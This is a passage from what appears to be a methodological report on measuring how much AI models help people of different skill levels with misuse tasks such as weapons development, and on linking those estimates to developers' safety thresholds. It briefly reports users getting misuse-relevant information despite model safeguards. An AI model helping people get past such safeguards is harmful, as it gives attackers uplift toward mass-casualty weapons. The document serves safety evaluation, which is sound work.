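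This design fails if uplift is largest for users of intermediate skill. In the three-group example, a trial of novices and experts would have to detect a gap of 4 points and would exclude the trained users, who gain the most. Specialists are also expensive to recruit, and the trial's average uplift doesn't describe any real population until researchers reweight it.

Researchers can use **stratified randomisation**, assigning people to arms separately within each skill group so that each group is split evenly. In a trial with 24 experienced people, tossing a coin for each would give a split of 17 to 7 or worse about 6% of the time. A 17 to 7 split increases the variance of that group's estimated uplift by about a fifth compared with an even split. The problem is worse in very small trials. If two of ten participants are experienced and researchers randomly put five people in each arm, there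 is a 44% chance that both experienced people end up in the same arm, and then the trial can't estimate uplift for experienced people.

Stratifying by skill takes almost no extra work, except that researchers must measure skill first. Hong and colleagues stratified by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, not by skill, to make sure there was enough laboratory space. The 2026 guidelines recommend stratifying by subject expertise and AI literacy, and assigning people in small balanced blocks within each group when a trial has fewer than 500 people. This protects against chance imbalances between the trial arms but can't make up for having too few experts.

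Pooling about twenty trials the size of Hong and colleagues' would provide the 3,100 people needed to find a 10-point gap. Each trial would have to include both skilled and unskilled people, because combining trials of novices with trials of experts mixes the effect of skill with differences in tasks and models. The trials would also need the same measures of skill and success. The guidelines ask researchers to prepare for pooling by using consistent measures, sharing anonymised data on each participant and publishing their interaction tests, including those that find nothing. Even then, twenty trials could take years, and the models would change in the meantime, so the pooled gap would be an average over models that may help novices and experts differently.

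Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers, possibly in a consortium, could instead run one or more large experiments, identify where in a task uplift occurs, and turn those points into benchmarks to test each new model. This would spread the cost of the experiments over many models. But a benchmark has no users, so it could reflect differences in skill only if it included versions of its questions that novices and experts had asked.

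## How can uplift be estimated and reported as a curve across skill?

Researchers who have recruited people with a wide range of skill don't need to sort them into novices and experts. They can use everyone's results at once to estimate an uplift-by-skill curve, a graph of τ(x) against a skill score x. The simplest way is to fit a regression with an access-by-skill term:

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂x + β₃(A × x) + error

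Here Y is the person's result, A is 1 for people with the model and 0 for people without it, and x is skill in standard deviations above or below the average. The control arm has A = 0, so its average result at skill x is β₀ + β₂x. The treatment arm's is (β₀ + β₁) + (β₂ + β₃)x. Subtracting one from the other gives

τ(x) = β₁ + β₃x

β₁ is the uplift at average skill, and β₃ is how much uplift changes with each extra standard deviation of skill. Cruces and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to their Argentine experiment, using a yes-or-no variable for higher education instead of a skill score. They designed the experiment around the interaction coefficient, which measured how much AI changed the gap between the two education groups, rather than estimating an average effect first and looking for differences later.

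### How the uncertainty grows away from the average

Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, give the variance of the estimated uplift at skill x:

Var(τ(x)) = Var(β₁) + x² Var(β₃) + 2x Cov(β₁, β₃)

If the arms are equal in size and results vary equally at every skill level, β₁ and β₃ have equal variances and are uncorrelated. The standard error of the uplift estimate at skill x is then √(1 + x²) times the standard error at average skill. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', the 95% interval at average skill is about ±15 points. Suppose such a trial estimated an uplift of 14 points at average skill, falling by 6 points for each additional standard deviation of skill.

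| Skill, in standard deviations from the average | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | +26 | ±34 (−8 to 60) |
| −1 | +20 | ±21 (−1 to 41) |
| 0 | +14 | ±15 (−1 to 29) |
| +1 | +8 | ±21 (−13 to 29) |
| +2 | +2 | ±34 (−32 to 36) |

The trial is least certain about the people at the two ends, who are often the ones a safety team asks about.

Researchers often want to know at which skill levels the interval excludes zero. Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman worked out how to find these levels in 1936, and statisticians call the result a Johnson–Neyman region. Its boundaries are the values of x at which the estimate equals the half-width of its interval, here where 14 − 6x = 15√(1 + x²). The solutions are −0.65 and −0.23, and the uplift is statistically significant only between them.

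The Johnson–Neyman region includes only people slightly below average, although the estimated uplift is larger for people further below average. They fall outside the region because the interval widens faster than the estimate rises. The region depends on where the trial is precise as well as on where the model helps, so it is a poor way to identify the users who gain, and it would be careless to report that the model helps only the people inside it.

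The region also involves many tests. Each interval in the table has a 95% chance of containing the true uplift at its own skill level, but the chance that all of them do is lower. If the model provides no uplift at any skill level, someone who scans the whole range for an interval that excludes zero will therefore find one more than 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues credit Justin Esarey and Jane Sumner with pointing this out in 2018, and recommend a band that contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. To build it, researchers resample their participants many times, refit the curve each time, and widen the band until 95% of the refitted curves lie completely inside it.

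For a straight line, this whole-curve band extends at most about 2.45 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the example, ±15 points at average skill becomes ±19, and the band includes zero at every skill level, so the region between −0.65 and −0.23 disappears.

### What a straight line hides

The regression forces uplift to change at a constant rate as skill increases. In the earlier three-group example, novices gained 6 points, trained users 20 and experts 10. With equal numbers in each group and evenly spaced skill scores, the best-fitting straight line gives 10, 12 and 14 points. The line therefore shows the largest gain for experts, although trained users gained twice as much. A larger trial would estimate the line more precisely but would not correct this error.

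Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu proposed a simple check in 2019, and Xu's later guide with Liu and Liu also recommends it. Researchers divide people into about three bins by skill, fit a separate line within each bin, and plot the uplift at the middle of each bin against the line fitted to everyone. If the points lie far from that line, the line is misleading. In one study of elections that Liu and colleagues reanalysed, the effect rose steadily with the moderator when estimated with a straight line, but the binned estimates were slightly negative, then clearly negative, then almost zero.

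Estimating uplift separately in each skill bin requires a lot of people. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes an experiment with 121 students in three groups. The researchers also split the students into thirds by their score on an earlier test, which left 10 to 17 students in each combination of group and third. If the outcome had been pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between two of these cells could have been about 20 percentage points. Bins this small can reveal only very large departures from a straight line.

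Smoother methods avoid sharp boundaries between bins. A spline joins short curves at points called knots, without jumps or corners. A common type with three knots needs only one more coefficient per arm than a straight line, which makes it practical in a trial of a few hundred people. A kernel estimator fits a separate regression at each skill level and gives more weight to people whose skill is close to that level. Liu and colleagues consider the kernel estimator typically sufficient for experimental data. Both methods can find a peak in the middle of the skill range, but they produce wide uncertainty bands wherever there are few people.

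No estimation method can make up for having too few participants at some skill levels. Liu and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether United Nations approval raises American support for military action. The published line had a clear slope, but six cases with UN approval produced almost all of it, and the study's conclusion concerned values of the moderator with almost no such cases. An uplift trial with only a few specialists would have the same weakness. A line fitted to its results would extend to the specialists' skill level, but the novices would determine most of its slope.

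### Borrowing strength between groups

Sometimes researchers have to report separate estimates for each group, perhaps because a policy distinguishes between people with and without a degree. Estimates for small groups are very noisy, but partial pooling, which Hong and colleagues used to combine their five tasks, can make them more stable.

Suppose that a trial's average uplift is 14 points, and a small group of chemistry graduates has an estimated uplift of 40 points with a standard error of 20. Suppose also that true uplift varies between groups with a standard deviation of 8 points. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the group's estimate and the overall mean. The weight on the group's own estimate is

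w = 8² / (8² + 20²) = 0.14

so the pooled estimate is 14 + 0.14 × (40 − 14), or about 18 points. Its standard error is about 7 points instead of 20. Most of the 26-point difference from the average is probably luck, since a spread of 8 points between groups makes a true uplift of 40 very unlikely.

The result depends heavily on the between-group spread, which researchers rarely know.

| Assumed spread between groups | Weight on the group's own estimate | Pooled estimate |
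| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1% | 14 points |
| 8 points | 14% | 18 points |
| 20 points | 50% | 27 points |
| 40 points | 80% | 35 points |

Researchers can estimate the spread of uplift across skill groups from the data, but three or four groups provide very little information about it. A report should therefore give the pooled estimate under more than one plausible value for that spread.

Partial pooling also understates the uplift of the group that gains most, which matters for misuse, although it is more accurate across all groups together. If chemistry graduates really did gain 40 points, repeated trials of the same size would give pooled estimates averaging 18. Reporting the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one shows a safety team how much pooling changed it. Researchers can also pull each group towards the uplift that the regression predicts at its skill level, instead of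 towards the overall mean. If the regression predicted 25 points for people as skilled as the graduates, the pooled estimate would be 27, provided the 8 points now describe how far groups typically lie from the regression line.

### Machine learning on many characteristics

With a skill score, x is a single variable, but researchers might want to know how uplift depends on education, laboratory experience, reasoning and chatbot use together, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance. Several machine-learning methods can estimate this. Many are *meta-learners*, procedures that turn any ordinary prediction method into an estimator of τ(x).

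| Method | How it estimates τ(x) | Main difficulty in a small trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-learner | Fits one model to both arms, with access as an input, and compares its predictions with and without access | The model can ignore access |
| T-learner | Fits a separate model to each arm and subtracts | Errors in either model look like differences in uplift |
| X-learner | Uses each arm's model to predict the other arm's missing results, then models the differences | Poor predictions carry over into the second step |
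| R-learner | Removes what the characteristics predict about results and access, then models what remains | The remainder is mostly noise |
| DR-learner | Corrects predicted uplift using each person's actual result, then models the corrected scores | Individual scores are extremely noisy |

*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) explains that an S-learner's model can leave out access because access is just one more input. This is most likely when uplift is small compared with the effect of skill, and the method may then wrongly estimate zero uplift for everyone.

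The DR-learner ("doubly robust") illustrates why these methods need so many people. Suppose a model predicts that a participant has a 40% chance of success with AI and 20% without it, and researchers assigned participants to the two arms with equal probability. The participant's score is the predicted uplift of 0.2, plus twice the prediction error if they had AI, or minus twice the error if they didn't. A participant with AI who succeeds scores 0.2 + 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.4, and one who fails scores 0.2 + 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.6. If the predictions are right, 40% of participants with AI succeed and their scores average 0.2. If the predictions are wrong, the scores across both arms still average the true uplift, because the researchers know the probability of assignment. But success and failure within an arm give scores 2 points apart, so estimating an uplift of 0.2 precisely takes many participants.

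A causal forest averages many trees, each of which repeatedly splits people by their characteristics to find groups with different effects. If a tree used the same people to choose its groups and estimate their effects, chance differences would show up as uplift. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) explains the usual protection, called honesty, which uses one part of the sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. In a trial of 150 people, that leaves about 75 for estimating effects. The estimate for a final group of 20, ten in each arm, would have a standard error of up to 22 percentage points.

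Instead of estimating a full curve, researchers can also test whether the people with the highest predicted uplift actually gain more. They use part of the sample to predict each person's uplift, sort everyone else into, say, five groups by that prediction, and compare the arms within each group. The resulting estimates, called sorted-group effects, show whether uplift varies, and researchers can then check whether the top group has more training or more experience with AI. In a trial of 150 people split in half, however, each of the five groups would have about 15 people, and its estimated uplift would have a standard error of up to 26 points. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* covers repeated splitting, which makes the result depend less on any single split but doesn't increase the sample size.

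Published analyses indicate how many participants these methods need. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), which analyses data on heart patients, chose the minimum size of a final group from 100, 200, 400 and 800 people. Even with a minimum of 100, a tree could not have split Hong and colleagues' 153 participants into two groups. The heart-patient analysis also refitted each method 50 times on different random splits of the data and took the median, because a single split could affect the answer.

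Liu and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data in which the effect followed a U-shaped curve. With 1,000 people, the kernel estimator came close to the true curve. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, did badly at that size, with a whole-curve band that included zero almost everywhere, and needed 10,000 people to do well. In a harder simulation with abrupt jumps, the simpler methods failed, and gradient boosting and random forests did best, again with thousands of people.

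Choosing a method is hard too, because predicted individual effects can't be checked against true ones in real data. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods on 117 datasets and found that the best one depended on the scoring measure. The method that predicted individual effects best in partly simulated data ranked about 13th, on average, at finding the 20% of people who gained most. Simple meta-learners with a good prediction method were consistently competitive with more specialised methods.

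Groups that researchers find by searching also need different statistics from groups they named in advance, because an ordinary confidence interval for the most striking group doesn't account for the many groups the search rejected. Berk, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects*, faced this problem in a trial of minimal supervision for low-risk people on probation.

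For a trial of 50 to 200 people, a regression on one skill score, chosen beforehand, uses the data better than any of these methods. Researchers could later apply machine learning to pooled trials, if the trials recorded the same characteristics.

### An invented trial, from table to figure

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people, from complete beginners to recent graduates, for a harmless computer-based task. Everyone first takes a practical test without AI, and scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The researchers divide people into quarters by score, then randomly give half of each quarter the model and the internet and the other half the internet alone.

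| Quarter by test score | People per arm | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 50 | 4% | 12% | +8 points (−3 to 19) |
| Second | 50 | 10% | 26% | +16 points (1 to 31) |
| Third | 50 | 20% | 42% | +22 points (4 to 40) |
| Highest | 50 | 42% | 68% | +26 points (7 to 45) |
| Everyone | 200 | 19% | 37% | +18 points (10 to 26) |

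A straight-line regression estimates uplift as τ(x) = 18 + 7.2x, where x is the number of standard deviations above the average score. The 95% interval for the slope is about −0.5 to 15, so the trial suggests, but does not establish, that more skilled people gain more.

The researchers also fit a logistic regression, which keeps each arm's success curve between 0% and 100%. They include the access-by-skill term to let the two curves have different slopes, though here the slopes turn out equal. They then convert the curves back into success rates and subtract one from the other.

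| Test score | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | Whole-curve 95% band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.9% | 5.5% | +3.6 points | −3 to 11 |
| 40 | 5.5% | 14.8% | +9.3 points | −2 to 20 |
| 50 | 14.8% | 34.3% | +19.5 points | 7 to 32 |
| 60 | 34.3% | 61.1% | +26.8 points | 8 to 46 |
| 70 | 61.1% | 82.5% | +21.4 points | −7 to 50 |

The band here extends 2.6 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The researchers find this multiplier by resampling. The band excludes zero for scores between about 43 and 65. Ordinary intervals would exclude zero for scores from 38 to 70.

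The researchers present these results in a figure with three panels, one above the other, which share a horizontal axis of test scores.

The top panel shows each arm's success curve, with dots for the success rates in the four quarters. Readers can see how far the dots lie from the curves and that the control arm starts near zero, neither of which a graph of the difference alone would show. They can also calculate a risk ratio from the two curves if that scale suits their question better.

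The middle panel shows the uplift, the vertical distance between the two curves. It rises from about 4 points at a score of 30 to about 27 points just above 60, then falls. The shaded whole-curve band is narrow on the left and wide on the right, so the fall could easily be an artefact of the fitted shape. As a check, dots with intervals show the uplift in each quarter.

The bottom panel shows a histogram of test scores for each arm. Most people scored between 40 and 60, and only about five in each arm scored above 70. Vertical lines at 30 and 70 in all three panels mark the range that contains about 95% of participants, and the curves stop at these lines.

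Stopping there matters because the straight line and the logistic curves give very different predictions outside the range, even though both come within about 2 points of the observed uplift in every quarter. For a specialist who would score 90, the straight line predicts an uplift of 47 points and the logistic curves predict 4. The straight line's prediction is impossible, since it implies that 126% of such specialists would succeed with the model. The logistic prediction is possible, but the trial provides no evidence for it because nobody with a score near 90 took part.

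### How much skill is the model worth?

The top panel contains a second measure of the model's effect. With the model, people who scored 50 succeed 34% of the time. Without it, people need a score of 60 to do as well. The *horizontal gap* between the curves is therefore 10 points on the test, or one standard deviation of skill. In symbols, it is the number h for which

p₀(x + h) = p₁(x)

In this trial the gap is 10 points at every skill level, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15. The latent-skill account predicts a constant gap. Under the substitution account, the gap would shrink as skill rises and reach zero for people who are as good as the model.

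The risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio can rank the same groups differently. The horizontal gap between the curves avoids this problem because rescaling the vertical axis doesn't change it. But the gap depends on how researchers measure skill. A ten-point gap means little to a reader who doesn't know what the test contains, so a report should explain how a person who scores 50 differs from one who scores 60.

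Noise in the test also makes the gap look too large. It flattens the success curves without changing the average vertical distance between them, so it takes a larger difference in test score to make up the same difference in success. If the curves were roughly straight and the test's reliability were 0.6, a measured gap of 10 points would correspond to only 6 points of true skill.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) comes close to reporting a horizontal gap. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test after a study session than those without. Among students without AI, a college grade average one standard deviation higher predicted a test score about 0.22 standard deviations higher. Dividing 0.28 by 0.22 suggests that AI access was worth about 1.3 standard deviations of grades. Because grades are a noisy measure of ability,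 AI access was probably worth fewer standard deviations of ability. The calculation also assumes that the relationship between grades and test scores is linear and the same for everyone.

Researchers can sometimes learn about the size of the horizontal gap from an incomplete trial. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of four tests. Unless the experts' shorter time limit explains the result, AI helped the novices more on those three tests than the experts' extra knowledge would have.

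A trial can't measure the horizontal gap at success rates its control curve doesn't reach. In the invented trial, people who scored 70 succeeded 82% of the time with the model. Matching them without it would take a score of about 80, which is higher than any participant scored, so the report should say that the gap is unknown there. The gap also compares different people, so it doesn't show how much training a novice would need to do as well as someone with the model.

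### Curves from trials of AI

The closest published example of such a figure comes from tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with a control group on questions from the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. It divided students into four groups by their pre-tutoring test scores and plotted how much more each group learned with AI than the control group did, with 95% intervals. In the quantitative section, the two lower groups gained significantly more with AI (P < 0.001), but the result for the highest group was inconclusive (P = 0.129).

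This study is a good model for a misuse trial because the researchers measured skill before the treatment and plotted uplift at several skill levels instead of reporting one slope. But each interval applies to only one group, so together they don't form a band for the whole curve. Students with high scores also had less room to improve, which could explain why their gain was unclear.

Other trials of AI in education have published only the interaction terms. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) estimated four, for two measures of students' background in each of two subjects. All four were positive (+1.13 and +1.05 in Python, +0.13 and +0.03 in game theory), which would mean stronger students gained more, but none was statistically significant. The researchers treat the pattern as exploratory.

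The misuse trials described earlier have reported averages for each group or single interaction terms. Hong and colleagues, for example, summarised the effect of biology experience as a change in an odds ratio. They could have used their data to plot curves of success at growing cells against experience, with a histogram showing that most participants were near the bottom of the experience scale. The wide uncertainty band at higher experience levels would have shown that the trial provided little evidence about more experienced people.

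### What to report

Some of the following items come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which asks researchers to compare their sample with the target population, to state openly when a trial is too small for subgroup analysis, and to set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis. The others follow from the difficulties above. A report of uplift across skill should include:

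1. The skill measure, when participants took it, and its reliability.
2. The target population, and how the people in each arm compare with it.
3. Which moderators and which curve shape the researchers chose before seeing the results. They should label everything else exploratory.
4. The number of people and the number of successes in each arm, for several skill groups, so that others can refit the curve or pool it with theirs.
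5. A success curve for each arm as well as the difference between them.
6. The uplift in percentage points at several skill levels, with a whole-curve band and the method used to calculate it.
7. The access-by-skill interaction with its interval and exact P-value, next to the smallest difference that would matter for a decision. If the trial was too small to detect that difference, the report should say so.
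8. A check on the shape of the curve, using bins or a spline.
9. A histogram of skill in each arm, with curves that stop where the participants do.
10. The horizontal gap and its interval, wherever the control curve reaches far enough.

The guidelines recommend stating the average result, and researchers can add two sentences about the curve. For the invented trial, these might read: "The estimated uplift was 9 points at a test score of 40 and 27 points at a score of 60, but the trial was too small to establish that uplift rises with skill. We would need more evidence to apply these results to people who score above 70 or to laboratory work."

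## How should uplift that varies between users enter a safety decision?

Developers already define safety thresholds for particular kinds of user, so a trial's average uplift can't show on its own whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, labelled CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's reports on individual models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to produce and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities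 but falls short of CB-2.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of February 2025, instead described the attacker by resources, with a threshold based on significant help to a low-resourced actor.

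| Threshold | Who the developer has in mind | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1, OpenAI High | People with basic technical training | Uplift in the lower part of the skill range, above complete beginners |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a top specialist | Whether the team does as well with the model as with a specialist |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Uplift at the top of the skill range, and tests of the model alone |
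| Google DeepMind's 2025 level | People with few resources | Uplift among people with little money or equipment, whatever their skill |

Existing trials fit these descriptions only roughly. The ten people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues had backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, so they had less technical training than the people CB-1 describes. Hong and colleagues' laboratory volunteers were a closer match, since half came from biology-related fields.

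CB-2 also requires a different comparison from the one in most trials. Suppose a team succeeds at a stand-in task 5% of the time alone and 20% of the time with the model. The uplift is 15 points, but whether the model meets the threshold depends on how the same team would do with a specialist and no model. The model replaces the specialist if that team would succeed 15% of the time, but not if it would succeed 40% of the time. This comparison measures the horizontal gap between two success curves at one point. It requires a trial with three arms: the team alone, with the model, and with a specialist.

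The thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" without saying how many points of uplift would count, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide. The type of user also changes between versions of the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold concerning "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026), and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons again. A trial that reports uplift only for the type of user in the current policy may not help with the next version.

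### From a trial's participants to the people of concern

Suppose a trial has estimated uplift at several skill levels, and a safety team wants to know the average uplift in its target population, the people the decision is about. The team takes the same weighted average that gives a trial's ATE, but uses the target population's shares instead of the participants':

target effect = Σ τ(x) f(x)

Here f(x) is the share of the target population with skill x. To get the number of extra successes, the team multiplies the result by the number of people who would make an attempt.

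Suppose 1,000 unskilled people and 20 skilled people would attempt a harmful task, and a model raises the success rate by 0.5 percentage points for the unskilled and 20 percentage points for the skilled. The model then causes 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 extra successes among the unskilled and 20 × 0.20 = 4 among the skilled. The average uplift is 9/1,020, or about 0.9 percentage points.

A trial with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled volunteers would correctly find an average uplift of 10.25 points. Applying this figure to the 1,020 people would predict about 105 extra successes instead of 9.

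No one knows how many people would attempt such a task, so the table shows total extra successes, allowing for each count to be several times smaller or larger.

| | 5 skilled people | 20 skilled people | 80 skilled people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 unskilled people | 2.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 unskilled people | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 3,000 unskilled people | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The total varies twelvefold even though the uplift at each skill level stays the same. Which group accounts for more of the extra successes depends only on the ratio of skilled to unskilled people. A skilled person gains 40 times as many points as an unskilled person, so the skilled group accounts for more if there is more than one skilled person for every 40 unskilled people. A safety team may find this ratio easier to judge than either count.

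In May 2025, Anthropic wrote in its changelog that its main concern for the weapons threshold then in force involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". But skilled people also try to use these models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's finding of about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions in 30 days of activity. Most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science, so the figure does not measure the number of attackers.

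Uplift estimates are uncertain, especially for unskilled users. If a trial gives 200 unskilled people the model and none succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, about 15 of every 1,000 such users would succeed.

### Harm, safeguards and people who would not otherwise try

The calculation treats every success as equally harmful. If a skilled person's success did ten times as much damage as an unskilled person's, the 4 extra successes among the skilled would do as much harm as 40 among the unskilled, and the skilled group would account for most of the added harm. Developers make a similar distinction when they set separate thresholds for known and new weapons. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

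Safeguards also stop some users more often than others. Suppose a model's refusals and filters stop 95% of unskilled people and half of skilled people, and anyone they stop gains nothing. Extra successes then fall from 5 to 0.25 among the unskilled and from 4 to 2 among the skilled. Safeguards that work mainly on unskilled users therefore leave most of the remaining risk with skilled users.

Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection for CB-2, with safeguards that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. According to the threat report that The Western Journal quotes, the company aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because those models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user. It says it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. Even for novices, 95% would have been optimistic in 2025. In Zhang and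 colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting misuse-relevant information despite the safeguards.

A model may also change how many people try, which a trial can't measure because it assigns the task to everyone. Suppose the 1,000 unskilled people succeed 0.1% of the time without the model and 0.6% with it, and the model's availability leads another 500 to try. Expected successes rise from 1 to 9, so the model adds 8 instead of the 5 it would add without the extra attempts. Knowing how many more people would try is more useful than knowing the uplift to another decimal place, and the evidence would have to come from law enforcement, intelligence or studies of past attackers.

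### When no participant resembles the target

Researchers can reweight a trial to match a target population only if both arms include people at every skill level in that population, a condition statisticians call overlap. Each participant with skill x gets the weight f(x)/s(x), where f(x) is the share of the target population with skill x and s(x) is the share of the trial's participants with that skill.

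Suppose a trial has 150 participants, of whom 6 are skilled, and the target population is 30% skilled. Reweighting to match the target gives each skilled participant a weight of 7.5 and each unskilled participant 0.73. The reweighted estimate depends so heavily on six people that it is only about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 54 people. If the trial has no skilled participants, s(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Analysts can still extrapolate from a fitted curve, but the two curves fitted to the invented trial of 400 people predicted 47 points and 4 points for the same specialist.

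The alternative is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Economist Charles Manski set out such bounds for treatment effects in 1990. Suppose a trial tested only unskilled people, but separate evidence shows that skilled people succeed 30% of the time without the model. Their success rate with the model can't exceed 100%, so their uplift is at most 70 percentage points. The table assumes that the model adds 5 successes among the unskilled and shows how the range for the 20 skilled people depends on which assumptions the team accepts.

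| Assumption about skilled people | Their uplift | Total extra successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −30 to +70 points | −1 to 19 |
| The model doesn't lower their success rate | 0 to +70 points | 5 to 19 |
| It also multiplies their odds of success by at most 4.5 | 0 to +36 points | 5 to 12 |

Each row's range is narrower than the one above because it adds an assumption, and a reader who rejects that assumption can use the row above. The ranges may be wide, but they can settle some decisions. If the developer's limit were 25 extra successes, the model would be below it under any of the three assumptions. If the limit were 10, no row would show whether the model is below it, and the developer would know it needs to test skilled people.

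### What volunteers can't stand in for

Reweighting adjusts only for characteristics that the researchers measured. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The interviewees said that volunteers differ from real attackers in motive, incentives and constraints. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed examined, at least in part, whether a model could enable worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper contains little about how developers handle these problems in their own trials.

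An attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a study because pay affects both the AI group and the control group. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants on written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave the control group little reason to cheat but also gave everyone less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have. A large bonus would make participants try harder, but as Paskov and colleagues point out, it would also tempt the control group to use AI secretly.

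Persistence can raise or lower uplift. In the earlier five-step example, allowing ten attempts raised the novice's uplift and lowered the expert's. A trial with a deadline measures uplift for people who give up at the deadline.

Money can also raise or lower uplift. A well-funded team can hire a specialist, which leaves less for the model to add, or buy better equipment and skilled labour, which removes the obstacles that stop a novice from using the model's advice. Reweighting can't show which effect is larger if no participants had such resources. Researchers could learn something about this by randomly giving some teams a larger budget for a harmless task.

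Practitioners also doubt whether the tasks are realistic. One planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that if the test environment doesn't resemble the real world, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

### Today's users and more practised ones

One interviewee said that people often confuse two questions. The first is how well people can use AI for a task now. The second, which usually matters more for safety, is how well they would do if a developer released the model and "in the next few years people become much better at using AIs".

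The reweighting formula can represent this difference if x includes skill with AI. Suppose the model adds 2 points for unskilled people who are practised with AI and a third of a point for those who aren't. If 10% of the 1,000 unskilled people are practised, the average uplift is 0.5 points and the model causes 5 extra successes, as before. If 60% are practised three years later, the average rises to 1.3 points and the same model causes 13 extra successes.

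Zhang and colleagues' novices could have scored about 24 points higher on the molecular biology test by copying the models' answers, which suggests that users have a lot to learn about using models. People may not close this gap quickly, because they need to know when to trust the model. But the gap makes an estimate from today's users a poor guide to what a released model will eventually enable.

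Researchers can estimate uplift for future users by training participants thoroughly before assigning them to groups or by recruiting people who already use AI heavily. The distinction between current and future users matters most for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten its safeguards as users improve, but nobody can recall published weights.

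### Reporting only the average

Some researchers would report only the average uplift because trials are too small to estimate subgroup effects reliably. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Choosing a single average in advance also gives a developer less opportunity to search for a reassuring subgroup.

These are good reasons not to make confident claims about subgroups. But anyone who applies the average to a population with a different mix of users is also making a confident claim, that uplift is the same for everyone. In the earlier example, this mistake raised the estimate from 9 extra successes to 105. Paskov and colleagues also note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects.

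The average effect is enough when a trial recruits only the kind of person the threshold describes. The average in a trial of 300 people with undergraduate science degrees would directly estimate the conditional effect that a developer needs for CB-1. The trial would provide no evidence about CB-2, so the developer would need a separate trial for that.

### Testing only the most capable user

A developer could instead test only experts, giving them the best available tools and a model that doesn't refuse. If they can't do the harmful task, it is reasonable to think that less skilled users can't either. This approach needs few participants, doesn't require guessing how many attackers there are, and resembles how security teams test a system against a strong attacker.

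Experts may have the highest success rate without having the highest uplift. In the three-group example, experts gained 10 points and trained users gained 20. A developer with a limit of 15 points would have released the model if it had tested only experts.

What the experts' result does limit is everyone else's success rate with the model, provided that less skilled people don't do better than experts. In symbols,

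τ(x) ≤ p₁(expert) − p₀(x)

If experts with the model succeed 70% of the time and novices without it succeed 2% of the time, the novices' uplift is at most 68 points. That bound is of little use if their true uplift is 6 points. But if experts with the model succeed only 1% of the time, nobody's uplift can exceed 1 point, so the test is most informative when the experts fail. Even a 1-point uplift could mean 10 extra successes among 1,000 unskilled people.

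Experts may not always do best. They may reject good advice that a novice would follow, and on some computer tasks the model does better alone than with a person. Developers should therefore also test the model alone, and choose testers who are experts in using AI, not only in biology. If the model alone and the experts using it both do badly on a task at least as easy as the harmful one, the developer may not need a larger trial.

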